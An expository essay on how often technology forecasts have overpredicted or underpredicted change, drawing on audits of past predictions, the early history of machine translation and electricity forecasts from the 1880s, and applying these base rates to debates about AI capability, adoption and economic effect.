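# Base rates for dramatic and incremental outcomes in forecasts of transformative technology

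## What counts as a dramatic or an incremental outcome

Technology forecasters try to predict what a new technology will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much it will change the economy. Their past predictions about electricity, computers and artificial intelligence (AI) show how often they have expected too much and how often too little. These frequencies are base rates, which measure how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. Base rates are useful in the debate over AI. Some people expect AI to transform the economy within a decade, while others expect it to stop improving, stop spreading, or spread everywhere without changing growth or employment much.

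A single forecast can be wrong in both directions. On 7 January 1954 an IBM 701 computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a dictionary of 250 words and six rules for reordering words and choosing between meanings. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the demonstration, warned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. But in IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954), he also predicted that in five years, perhaps three, electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". Twelve years later a US government advisory committee, ALPAC (1966), found that there was no useful machine translation and no "immediate or predictable prospect" of any. Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC* that the committee's report ended substantial American funding for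 the field for some twenty years.

Dostert predicted too early a date but was, if anything, too cautious about the eventual scale. The concrete benefits he named were specialised ones, such as translations of current scientific papers for researchers and of basic reference works for poorer countries. Google Translate now covers almost 250 languages. More than a billion people a month use Google to translate around a trillion words, according to the company's own figures in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026).

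The criticism that Dostert was too bold is better supported than the criticism that he was too cautious, because he put a date on his early claim but never said that machine translation would stay small. He expected it to extend to everyday language once the technical dictionaries worked. Google's figures measure use rather than effects on trade or incomes, so they cannot show whether he underrated its economic effect.

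The best-known generalisation about such errors is Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was a policy analyst at the Stanford Research Institute and the Institute for the Future. According to Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), the bias arises because excited people lose sight of the mundane reasons why a technology has little immediate impact and overlook how its consequences compound. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* argues instead that technology forecasts are generally far too optimistic, with exceptions such as computers and wireless telephony. Neither rule is easy to test. Amara's law doesn't specify how long the short run is, so a defender can move the boundary after the fact, and "effect" could mean anything from a working prototype to a rise in national income.

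### Errors, base rates and reference classes

A forecast overpredicts if it calls for more change, or earlier change, than occurred, and underpredicts if it calls for less or later change. These labels suit forecasts that name a definite outcome but work poorly for probabilities. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance did not underpredict just because it happened. Probabilities are instead judged by calibration, which is how closely they match observed frequencies. Events given a 70% chance, for example, should happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. Even good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell one case from another, since anyone who gives the correct base rate for every case will be well calibrated.

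A base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster chooses as comparable. For AI, forecasters usually choose other general-purpose technologies. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out three criteria for these in 1995. The first two, as Jovanovic and Rousseau put them, are that the technology should spread to most sectors and that it should get better over time and so keep lowering costs for its users. The third is that it makes research elsewhere more productive, as when makers of other products build their own technical advances around better microchips.

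Economists disagree about how many general purpose technologies there have been. One list includes the waterwheel, steam, railways, lasers, the internet and even the factory system. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) worried that the concept was being applied too broadly, and suggested that some entries might be subcategories of a more fundamental breakthrough. The length of the list affects any base rate a forecaster derives from it.

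A worse problem is that every such list includes only technologies that spread. Estimating AI's prospects from the list alone is therefore survivorship bias, the error of judging only from cases that succeeded. Suppose commentators once predicted that 20 technologies would be transformative, that 6 of them went on to spread through most sectors, and that 4 of those 6 visibly raised economic growth. The base rate for a dramatic outcome is then 4 in 20 among the technologies that people had high hopes for, and 4 in 6 among the ones that spread. Both rates are correct, but choosing between them for AI requires first deciding how far AI has already come, which is part of what the base rate was supposed to help with.

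### Capability, adoption and effect

The question "Will AI be transformative?" conflates capability, adoption and effect, each of which can be forecast. Capability is what the technology can do. One measure of it for AI is the task horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The evaluation group METR publishes such measurements. Adoption is how widely and deeply people and firms use the technology. Effect is what that use does to the economy and society. Dostert's dated prediction was about capability, and Google's figures are about adoption.

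The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a related distinction in the slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper with Sayash Kapoor. He separates the invention of methods, such as large language models (the systems behind AI chatbots), from the innovation that turns them into products, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion follows, first among early adopters and then as people adapt what they do. He stresses the big gap between models and products. Someone who looks only at models will miss what happens in that gap.

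Each of the three targets has its own way of disappointing:

- A capability plateau is a scenario in which what AI systems can do stops rising, or rises far more slowly than before.
- An adoption plateau is a scenario in which AI keeps improving but its use stops spreading or deepening.
- An effect plateau is a scenario in which people use AI widely but growth and employment stay near their earlier trends. The economy still grows under an effect plateau, at about the rate it would have grown anyway.

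A technology's effect can plateau while its capability keeps improving, because a machine cannot save more than the cost of the task it takes over. ALPAC reported in the 1960s that federal agencies had spent about $20 million over ten years on research into machine translation and related subjects, more than the government spent on translation in one year. Even a flawless, free translating machine would therefore have saved the government less than $20 million a year on the work it was then paying for. Any larger gain would have to come from new uses, which take time to find.

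A technology can also be adopted without saving money. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division was already using human editors to correct computer translations, at $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33 for ordinary human translation.

Delay can produce the same result. Firms may have to rebuild their operations around a technology before it raises output. American factories did this with electric motors, and David and Wright place the motors' large productivity gains in the 1920s. Some benefits also never appear in the statistics, because gross domestic product (GDP) mostly counts what people pay for, and a tourist who translates a menu on a phone pays nothing. A cap on savings could be permanent, but an effect plateau caused by delay ends. A plateau scenario without a date is therefore hard to score, because "little effect by 2030" and "little effect ever"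 are separate forecasts, and the first could come true even if a very large change came later.

Conversely, if AI models stopped improving tomorrow, firms could keep building products from the existing ones for years, and use and economic effect could continue to rise. Evidence of a plateau in capability, use or economic effect is therefore only weak evidence of a plateau in the others.

Forecasters themselves keep the targets apart. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is a survey of academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public in the United States. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030 together with annual GDP growth of 2.5%, against a typical medium-run baseline of 2.0% from government agencies and private forecasters. (The Forecasting Research Institute, which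 studies forecasting methods, reports that the economists put 14% on an exceptionally rapid scenario for AI progress and 47% on a moderate one.)

An outcome is incremental if a quantity stays near its existing path and dramatic if it leaves that path by a wide margin, but "near" and "wide" need numbers. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, provide some from a model of the economy between 2026 and 2030. In their modest scenario, AI still adds less than half a percentage point to annual GDP growth in 2030 and raises unemployment by only 0.1 points. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in five years, compared with 35 years at 2% growth.

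The extreme case is clearly dramatic, but the modest end is harder to classify. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year is within the range of ordinary disagreement about growth, yet over 30 years it would leave the economy about 16% larger than 2% growth would. Two forecasters could predict this same outcome, and one could call it an effect plateau while the other calls it a real transformation of living standards.

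### Two yardsticks

Forecasting skill is judged against a baseline. Two common-sense baselines are the no-change forecast, which predicts that a quantity will stay at its present value, and trend extrapolation, which predicts that it will keep changing at its past rate. Neither requires any knowledge of the subject, so an expert who cannot beat them has added nothing to the existing data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared both baselines with the forecasts of 169 participants in a 2022 tournament. The participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

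Take a quantity that stands at 100 today and has been doubling every two years. The no-change forecast for four years ahead is 100. Trend extrapolation allows for two more doublings:

100 × 2^(4/2) = 400

Whether a no-change forecast or trend extrapolation looks more accurate can depend on how error is measured. Suppose a quantity stands at 100 and will reach 400 if it keeps doubling at its recent rate. The no-change forecast is 100 and the trend forecast is 400, so each is wrong by a factor of four if the other proves correct. If growth slows and the quantity ends at 200, both forecasts are wrong by a factor of two, but the no-change forecast has the smaller absolute error, 100 compared with 200.

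Extending a trend also requires choosing what to hold constant. The quantity rose from 50 to 100 over the past two years. Adding another 50 every two years gives a forecast of 200 in four years, while doubling every two years gives 400. Doubling is the natural rule for a quantity with steady percentage growth, but a short run of data may not show whether the quantity is growing by a fixed percentage or a fixed amount.

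Whether trend extrapolation is the dramatic or the incremental forecast depends on what is being forecast. For a quantity that has been rising steeply, such as the capability of AI systems, trend extrapolation is the dramatic forecast and no change, meaning a complete halt, is the incremental one. For GDP, trend extrapolation is the incremental forecast, because an effect plateau means that growth continues at about its old rate. A finding that trends usually continue would therefore be evidence against a capability plateau and for an effect plateau. Both trends can continue together only while the link between what AI can do and what the economy produces stays weak.

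### Kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on how often forecasters err in each direction.

- Scored archives are collections of old predictions that judges grade afterwards. They can show how often recorded predictions came true. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, describes how a researcher named Albright had eight experts independently rate 100 predictions from the book *The Year 2000* on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What?", and averaged their ratings. An archive cannot reveal the developments that nobody thought to predict.
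- Case histories follow one technology closely. They can show why a forecast failed and whether capability, adoption or effect held things up, though a single case gives no frequency.
- Economic measurements, such as productivity statistics, can show effect, usually years late and mixed with other causes.
- Time series of cost or performance can show how often trends continue, bend or jump. They allow a direct test of the two yardsticks.
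- Forecasting tournaments can show accuracy and calibration, because many people give probabilities on the same precisely worded questions. Their horizons tend to be short. In the tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015, as AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains, questions generally looked between a month and a year ahead. The organisers also picked questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, which leaves out the remote possibilities that matter most in arguments about AI.
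- Surveys can show what people now believe about outcomes decades away, and nothing about whether they are right until the date arrives.

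## Scored collections of old technology predictions

Most audits of old technology predictions have found that fewer than half came true. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared what Americans predicted about new technologies and their effects with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise, and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject.

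Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* did about as well. Albright's panel graded the book's 100 innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". About 45 counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best of five grades. According to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the panel gave some of its best ratings to the pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts directly to homes, and some of its worst to human hibernation lasting months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

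Other audits have graded the date as well as the event. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by this rule, but only 14% of longer ones.

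Open Philanthropy then commissioned a second audit from the same team, covering only forecasts at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the 30% rule to 423 forecasts from 16 reports. The reports date from 1964 to 2000 and cover technology, the economy, population, energy, the environment and natural resources. Of the 423 forecasts, 152 (36%) succeeded. The success rate was similar for shorter and longer forecasts, at 34% for those ten years ahead and 37% for those more than twenty years ahead. However, longer forecasts could be less precise and still succeed, because the rule allows an error of three years either side for a ten-year forecast and nine years either side for a thirty-year one.

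The same rule gave 14% in one collection of long-range forecasts and 36% in the other. The choice of documents probably explains much of the difference. Among the reports from which Mullins took at least 20 forecasts, success rates ranged from 16% for a 1964 survey of experts by the RAND Corporation to 68% for a NASA study that extended numerical trends.

Military forecasts scored highest. Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 statements about ground warfare around 2020 from works dated 1991 to 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded them, with partial credit, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1. The grading was lenient in one respect, because it measured capability and not adoption. A technology counted as available if any developed country had built a complete system and shown in tests that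 it worked, even if no army had bought it. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because armies often wait for a military need before they field new equipment.

Forecasters famous for having been right make a poor sample because of survivorship bias. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, therefore asked the research group Arb to score the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for something else. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and ignored their fiction. Leech (2022) wrote in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

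The table shows how many of their predictions were right. It uses the counts from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* for predictions at least 30 years ahead, excluding 69 that Arb found ambiguous or nearly right. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assumed the average period of the same writer's dated predictions. The figures for economy and culture are the total minus the technology predictions, and they cover predictions about how technology would interact with either.

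| Writer | All resolved | Rated difficult | Technology | Economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Total | 171 of 389 (44%) | 25 of 62 (40%) | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

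Arb's scorers rated a prediction as difficult if it went beyond the trend of its time, was oddly detailed or had no trend to go on. Difficult predictions did slightly worse than predictions overall, with 40% correct against 44%. This gap is due to Heinlein, who got only 1 of his 17 difficult predictions right and made 27% of the difficult predictions but 15% of all predictions. Without him, difficult predictions did better than predictions overall, with 24 of 45 correct (53%) against 152 of 329 (46%). Clarke made 277 of the 389 predictions, so the overall 44% mostly reflects his record.

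### Too much change or too little

A low hit rate doesn't show which way forecasters erred. Kahn and Wiener predicted that every innovation on their list would arrive, so every miss was an overprediction. Any underpredictions would be innovations missing from the list, and the panel did not look for those. Kott and Perconti see the same gap in their own audit and in the technology forecasting literature generally.

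Dates, unlike lists, can be wrong in either direction. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it, and Mullins concluded the same for long-range forecasts. This looks like evidence against the common view that technology forecasts run early. But an event that never happens has no date to compare with the forecast, so the finding covers only events that occurred. Mullins's counts imply the following division of the 423 forecasts:

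- In 152 cases (36%) the event occurred inside the allowed window.
- In 84 cases (20%) it occurred, but too early or too late.
- In 187 cases (44%) there is no recorded date of occurrence.

The finding that errors are balanced therefore leaves out more than two thirds of the failures. Many of these must be overpredictions, since they include events that forecasters expected and that never happened, but they can't all be. A forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.5% a year could fail because growth was faster. Mullins's researchers also did not look for a date when a forecast that something would stay the same failed.

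The sample also contained no forecasts that something would *not* happen before a certain date. Such forecasts fail when change is faster than expected. Kott and Perconti describe a more balanced set of predictions from 1981, in which nine developments in mental health care were expected to occur and nine others were not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right.

The two audits of dates thus support only the claim that a predicted event, if it happens, is about as likely to come early as late. Even this claim needs care, because vague wording can make an event look early. For example, the RAND survey of 1964 predicted that soldiers would have light rocket weapons by 1984, but the bazooka had appeared in 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misread what the experts meant. Mullins excluded 12 forecasts with errors of more than 23 years. The event came earlier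 than predicted in nine of them, and before the forecast itself in five of those nine.

The RAND survey suggests that the same forecasters can expect too many events to happen and also expect too long a wait for those that do. It supplied nearly all the forecasts that Mullins classed as expert opinion. Only 19 of the 58 expected events occurred, the lowest share for any method, but those 19 came six years sooner than predicted on average. Some of the six years may come from forecasts of things that already existed. In the earlier collection by Fye and colleagues, expert opinion produced the most forecasts whose events occurred. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. Experts did not have that advantage in Mullins's long-range forecasts.

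Wise made the most direct comparison between dramatic and incremental predictions, and found that predictions of a continuing status quo were neither significantly more nor less accurate than predictions of change. If forecasters had mainly erred by expecting too much change, predictions of continuity should have been clearly more accurate. They weren't, and since fewer than half of all the predictions came true, predictions of continuity must often have been wrong too. Wise's result counts against a large difference in accuracy between the two kinds of prediction, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

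Arb's difficulty ratings allow a rougher test of the same point, because many difficult predictions required more than the existing trend to continue. Asimov and Clarke got 53% of their difficult predictions right and 45% of the others, a gap that chance could easily produce with only 45 difficult cases. Heinlein did much worse on difficult predictions, getting 6% right compared with 42% of the others. However, the scorers knew how history had turned out when they judged difficulty, and a failed prediction may look more outlandish in hindsight than it did at the time.

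Forecasters also got some predictions right by being cautious. Karnofsky remarks that many of Clarke's correct predictions amount to saying that progress won't be too exciting, and that Heinlein got credit for ruling out time travel. One of Asimov's best predictions was also cautious, but it was far from obvious. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be in preparation.

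### Technology and its effects

Predictions about technology's effects on society have been right less often than predictions about the technology itself. Wise found a statistically significant difference between the two in the American predictions he studied. In Mullins's collection, 37% of technology forecasts succeeded but only about 18% of economic ones, the lowest rate among the six subjects. In Arb's data, 51% of the three writers' predictions about technology were right, compared with 35% of those about its interaction with the economy or culture, and each writer did worse on the second kind.

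All of these comparisons are confounded. More than half of Mullins's economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, a method that did poorly in general, and a forecast of economic growth has to get a number right, while a forecast of an invention may only need the invention to exist. But the three collections cover different periods and had different graders, so it would be odd if unrelated flaws produced the same ordering in all three. A good record in forecasting capability is therefore a weak reason to trust a forecast of effect. The comparisons don't show whether forecasters overestimated or underestimated effects, which would be the most useful thing to know when judging an effect plateau.

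Audits of adoption forecasts are rarer. Kott and Perconti mention TechCast, a project that forecasts the year a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. For forecasts made ten years ahead, its errors reportedly averaged about three years in one direction and one year in the other. That would be impressive accuracy, but the figures come from the project's own validation studies.

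Forecasts about computing and communications have been more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, sorted Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations into nine fields. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, and no other field did better than 50%. Kott and Perconti found a similar split within military technology. Their 38 statements about sensing, electronic warfare and command systems had an average accuracy score of 0.87, against 0.65 for 43 statements about weapons, protection and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than the rest, though their data didn't explain why. Albright suggests that computing forecasts did better because computing already had steady trends in cost and performance to extend. These results cover forecasts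 of things like satellite broadcasts and battlefield sensors, and predictions of human-level AI need to be scored separately.

### Kurzweil and the graders' rules

The futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions have received very different scores from different graders. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made detailed predictions about 2009 and 2019. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had volunteers rate the 172 predictions about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. Among nine volunteers he recruited directly, 42% of ratings were true or weakly true. In a second group, recruited through a volunteering site, 30% were. Kurzweil himself counted 102 correct out of 108, or by another tally 127 out of 147.

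Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. In a 2020 follow-up, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements. Karnofsky reports that 52% of the ratings were plainly false, and that false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. About 12% were plainly true and another 12% weakly true, so counting weakly true predictions as correct doubles Kurzweil's score.

Scores also depend on how a grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim about local roads true. The passage therefore scores 50% if it is graded as two predictions, but zero if it is graded as one prediction that has to be right throughout.

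People disagree about futurists' records in general because they make these choices differently. Karnofsky rates the record of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein as "fine" and Kurzweil's as between "mediocre" and "fine", finding Kurzweil too aggressive but with some notable hits. Harsher critics count a prediction as right only if it came true as written. By that standard, Kurzweil scores about 7% on a different list of his predictions, and other well-known futurists score 10% or less.

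Part of the disagreement is about what the score is for. Karnofsky wants to rebut the view that long-range forecasting is hopeless. He argues that someone who gets 40–50% of non-obvious predictions right is worth listening to, even if that person was far too confident. This is reasonable, but it depends on the predictions having been non-obvious, and Karnofsky concedes that he has no numerical benchmark for that. The critics ask whether anyone could have relied on the forecasts. For that purpose the strict rule is better, because a person planning for 2019 needed the whole picture, and a few correct clauses in an otherwise wrong description would have been little use.

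The direction of Kurzweil's errors is much less debatable. Karnofsky concludes that Kurzweil was too aggressive overall, and adds that Kurzweil will look prescient but early if his vision eventually comes true. Even then, the 2019 predictions could count as clear overpredictions because they specified a date.

Grading by hand is also slow, and Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, written for the organisation Sage, Spicer tried using language models for part of the work. On one newspaper article by Asimov, a model found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score. Results varied between runs, and even the more consistent of the two models he tried found between 12 and 17 predictions in the same article. The models tended to grade more harshly than Arb, and Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring the scores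 closer together, so some of the agreement results from those adjustments. Such automation could make it easier to apply one rule to many forecasters, but it would not shorten the slowest step, collecting the texts, which took five of Arb's eight weeks.

### Objections to the archives

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for audits like these and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from them. The first problem he lists is vague wording. For example, one forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet's forerunners were growing throughout those years, so the forecast could be judged true or false depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

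Even precise forecasts can be impossible to check if nobody kept the right statistics. Mullins started with 761 usable forecasts and could check only 435 of them. If forecasts that are easy to check are easier or harder to get right than the others, the 36% success rate is off by an unknown amount.

Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. For *The Year 2000*, however, Muehlhauser was able to work out roughly what probabilities Kahn and Wiener had in mind. They wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the claims that the 100 innovations were very likely. They then listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the first 100 above 83%. About 45% of those came true,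 so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident even if they meant something looser by "very likely".

The scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Nobody can say whether 45% is good without knowing what a no-change forecast, a trend extrapolation or a poll of educated people would have scored. As a baseline, Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, assuming that an event is equally likely to occur in any year of a 59-year span. Mullins's conclusion that every forecasting method beats guessing doesn't follow, because Mullins tested only whether each method did significantly *worse* than 21%. Expert opinion scored 17%, which was lower than 21% but not significantly so. Muehlhauser doesn't find the random-guess model convincing.

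He also points out that the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since hardly anyone planned to check, and that the audits were not experiments, so they can't show which methods make forecasts more accurate. For example, quantitative trend forecasts in Mullins's sample succeeded 49% of the time, far more often than expert opinion, but they came from only three reports. Two of those were about population and agriculture, subjects that may be easier to predict than the inventions that RAND's experts considered.

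These objections make absolute hit rates unreliable. The 36% for Mullins's forecasts and the 76% for military ones come from different rules applied to different kinds of claim, so their average would be meaningless. Comparisons within one collection are more reliable, because the same graders applied the same rule to both sides. In at least three collections, forecasts about computing were right more often than forecasts about other fields, and in at least three, forecasts about technology were right more often than forecasts about its effects. These gaps could still reflect differences in difficulty, since forecasters may have made safer claims about computers than about weapons. Differences between graders don't affect Wise's finding about the status quo either, but no second audit has repeated it as directly. The evidence of overconfidence is also fairly robust, because no plausible regrading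 would raise Kahn and Wiener's hit rate from 45% to above 83%, or Kurzweil's from 42% to the 86% or more that he claimed.

### Probabilities over 25 years

A better test would collect probabilities on precisely worded questions and wait for the outcomes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this on a small scale in 1988 and 1997. He asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and about changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022. He chose slow-moving subjects, in which between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years, so that forecasters had a reasonable chance of doing well without the questions being trivial.

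Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on borders, where specialists had no advantage at short range. Some long-range skill therefore exists, but it depends on the subject and on a few events. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have vanished if a nuclear war had occurred. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small, the probability scale was flawed and the forecasters had little time to think.

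They also describe an arithmetical mistake that can push long-range forecasts in either direction. If an event has the same probability *f* each year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in *T* years is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A change with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 22% chance of happening within 25 years and a 63% chance within a century. Using the yearly figure for the whole century gives 1%, which greatly underpredicts change, while adding up the yearly figures gives 100%, which overpredicts it.

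## Forecasts about electricity from 1880 and what happened

Electricity is useful for studying why technology forecasts fail, because inventors, engineers and journalists made many predictions about it from the 1880s on, and historians have since dated the main stages of its spread. Economists who study general-purpose technologies also treat it as a model case.

### The electric light and the British boom

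In October 1878 the American inventor Thomas Edison announced an electric lamp soft enough for ordinary homes, and gas company shares fell sharply. Existing electric lights were arc lamps, which were too harsh for living rooms. According to Gooday's *Electrical futures past* (2005), Edison told newspapers in the summer of 1880 that he had eliminated "all the obstacles" to using electric light as a cheap substitute for gas. That October, in an article called "The Success of the Electric Light", he admitted that he had not delivered. Other electrical experts had declared his system a failure, and he conceded that people might well ask whether he had duped them. He asked for patience, pointing out that eminent scientists had once called ocean steamships and undersea telegraph cables impossible.

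Edison's company began selling electricity from its Pearl Street station in New York in September 1882, about two years after he said no obstacles remained. The light cost much more than gas. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, the station made no money at first but grew from 59 customers to more than 500 by 1884, and it ran until 1895. Gooday describes it as a commercial failure and wrongly says it closed by 1884.

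The experts who called the system a failure are harder to score, because they could have meant either that it did not yet work as promised or that it never would. The first claim was right, as Edison himself said, but the second was proved wrong within a few years. W. H. Stone's June 1879 article, "The Collapse of the Electric Light", is ambiguous in the same way. Ptak (2008) considers it correct in a limited way, because Edison did not have a long-lasting lamp until several months later.

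British investors acted on a similar forecast. According to *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025), 39 electrical ventures raised £2.2 million in cash from the public in 1882. Edison had raised only about £370,000 by 1886. Nearly half of the British money went to Anglo-American Brush, which owned the rights to an American arc-lighting system, and to the companies that bought licences from it.

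In August 1882 the directors of Anglo-American Brush paid out the licence money as a special dividend instead of using it to develop the equipment. In December they demanded more cash from shareholders to repay undisclosed bank loans. Shares in the most important licensee, which had peaked at £12 in June, had fallen to £3 by the end of the year. The technology had also disappointed, because the standard generator powered too few lamps to make light as cheaply as investors had expected, and the indoor lamp that the company had added was worse than its rivals'.

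Because mismanagement caused much of the crash, it is weak evidence that investors had overrated electricity itself. But the crash did slow electrification. Kennedy and Delargy argue that British electrical engineering firms lost their access to finance, so that when large-scale supply began after 1888, it was slow and expensive. Other historians have blamed the Lighting Act of 1882, which Parliament amended in 1888. Kennedy and Delargy agree that the Act discouraged investment, but find that it did not stop entrepreneurs who saw the possibilities.

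Excessive optimism can therefore delay the change it predicts, but it can also speed that change up. Gooday thinks that extravagant writing about an electrical future persuaded many householders to install electricity. In both cases the forecasts influenced the outcomes, unlike forecasts of the weather.

### Predictions for homes, factories and railways

Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) described the year 2000 as an age of equality and fully electrified homes. It sold hundreds of thousands of copies, and engineers began to write similar predictions. Many of them had a commercial interest in electricity. Arthur Kennelly was Edison's senior electrician, and James Gordon was a consultant looking for customers.

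In February 1894 the editors of four electrical journals described in the Baltimore Sun's *Electricity in 1900* what they expected over the next few years. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) quotes forecasts that engineers made at technical meetings. The table compares some of these predictions, and some that Gooday describes, with what happened.

| Forecast | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kennelly, 1890: electricity can run burglar alarms, clocks, carpet sweepers and temperature controls in the home | Capability | Right |
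| Park Benjamin, inventor, 1890: wireless telegraphs and telephones, trains at 300 miles an hour, tastes and smells sent by wire for medical diagnosis | Capability | Right on wireless; trains have reached that speed only in trials; doctors do not diagnose by transmitted smell |
| Editor of *Electric World*, 1894: electric traction will replace all other kinds in cities | Adoption | Largely right for the next two decades, until motor vehicles spread |
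| Editor of *Electric World*, 1894: motors will take over more and more of the steam engine's work | Adoption | Right, with no date given |
| Editor of *Electric Power*, 1894: by 1900, people of moderate means will probably be able to cook with electricity | Adoption | Much too early |
| G. S. Dunn, engineer, 1904: even very small machines will soon have their own motors | Adoption | Right, but individual motors became the usual method only around the 1920s |
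| Gordon, 1892: most manual labour will become unnecessary | Effect | Wrong |
| Gordon, 1892: an era of material prosperity will follow | Effect | Broadly right, though electricity was only one cause |

The capability forecasts were mostly right, but some were fanciful. In 1892 the chemist William Crookes expected wireless telegraphy soon, and in the same article he suggested that electricians should try to control the weather. The editor of *Electric Power* expected a lamp without a filament, perhaps a long glass tube casting soft light on the ceiling, to replace the incandescent bulb by 1900. The fluorescent tube, which fits that description fairly well, went on sale in 1938. Some writers foresaw a device but not what would make it obsolete. The University of Houston's *Electric Hope in 1889* describes magazine articles that correctly expected electric motors to drive torpedoes, but also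 emphasized searchlights for finding enemy ships, a job that radar and sonar later took over.

A few experts expected too little. In *Future Electrical Development*, published in July 1892, the electrical inventor Elihu Thompson saw no great revolutions ahead for the telegraph, though he hoped for wireless signals soon, perhaps carrying a mile or so through fog. Nine years later, Guglielmo Marconi sent a wireless signal across the Atlantic.

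Forecasters who gave dates for adoption usually expected it too soon, though they often knew what the obstacle was. The editor of *Electric Age* expected homes and shops to have electric heating by 1900, and wrote that the system was entirely practicable and that only its cost remained in question. Cost was the obstacle, but it fell more slowly than he expected. In 1899 only 3% of American homes had even electric light, which needs far less power than a heater or a stove.

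City transport was an exception. Electric trolleys spread fast, and by 1907 people in big American cities rode them almost daily, according to the University of Houston. Electricity was less successful on long-distance railways. In the newspaper report *Electricity Taking the Place of Steam*, Thompson predicted that large railways between cities would run on electricity "in the near future". Edison thought 100 miles an hour practical for electric trains, according to the Thames Advertiser's *Edison's Electric Railway* (1892). The editor of *Electric World* thought electric power improbable on long trunk lines. He was mostly right about the United States, where railways generally replaced steam with diesel.

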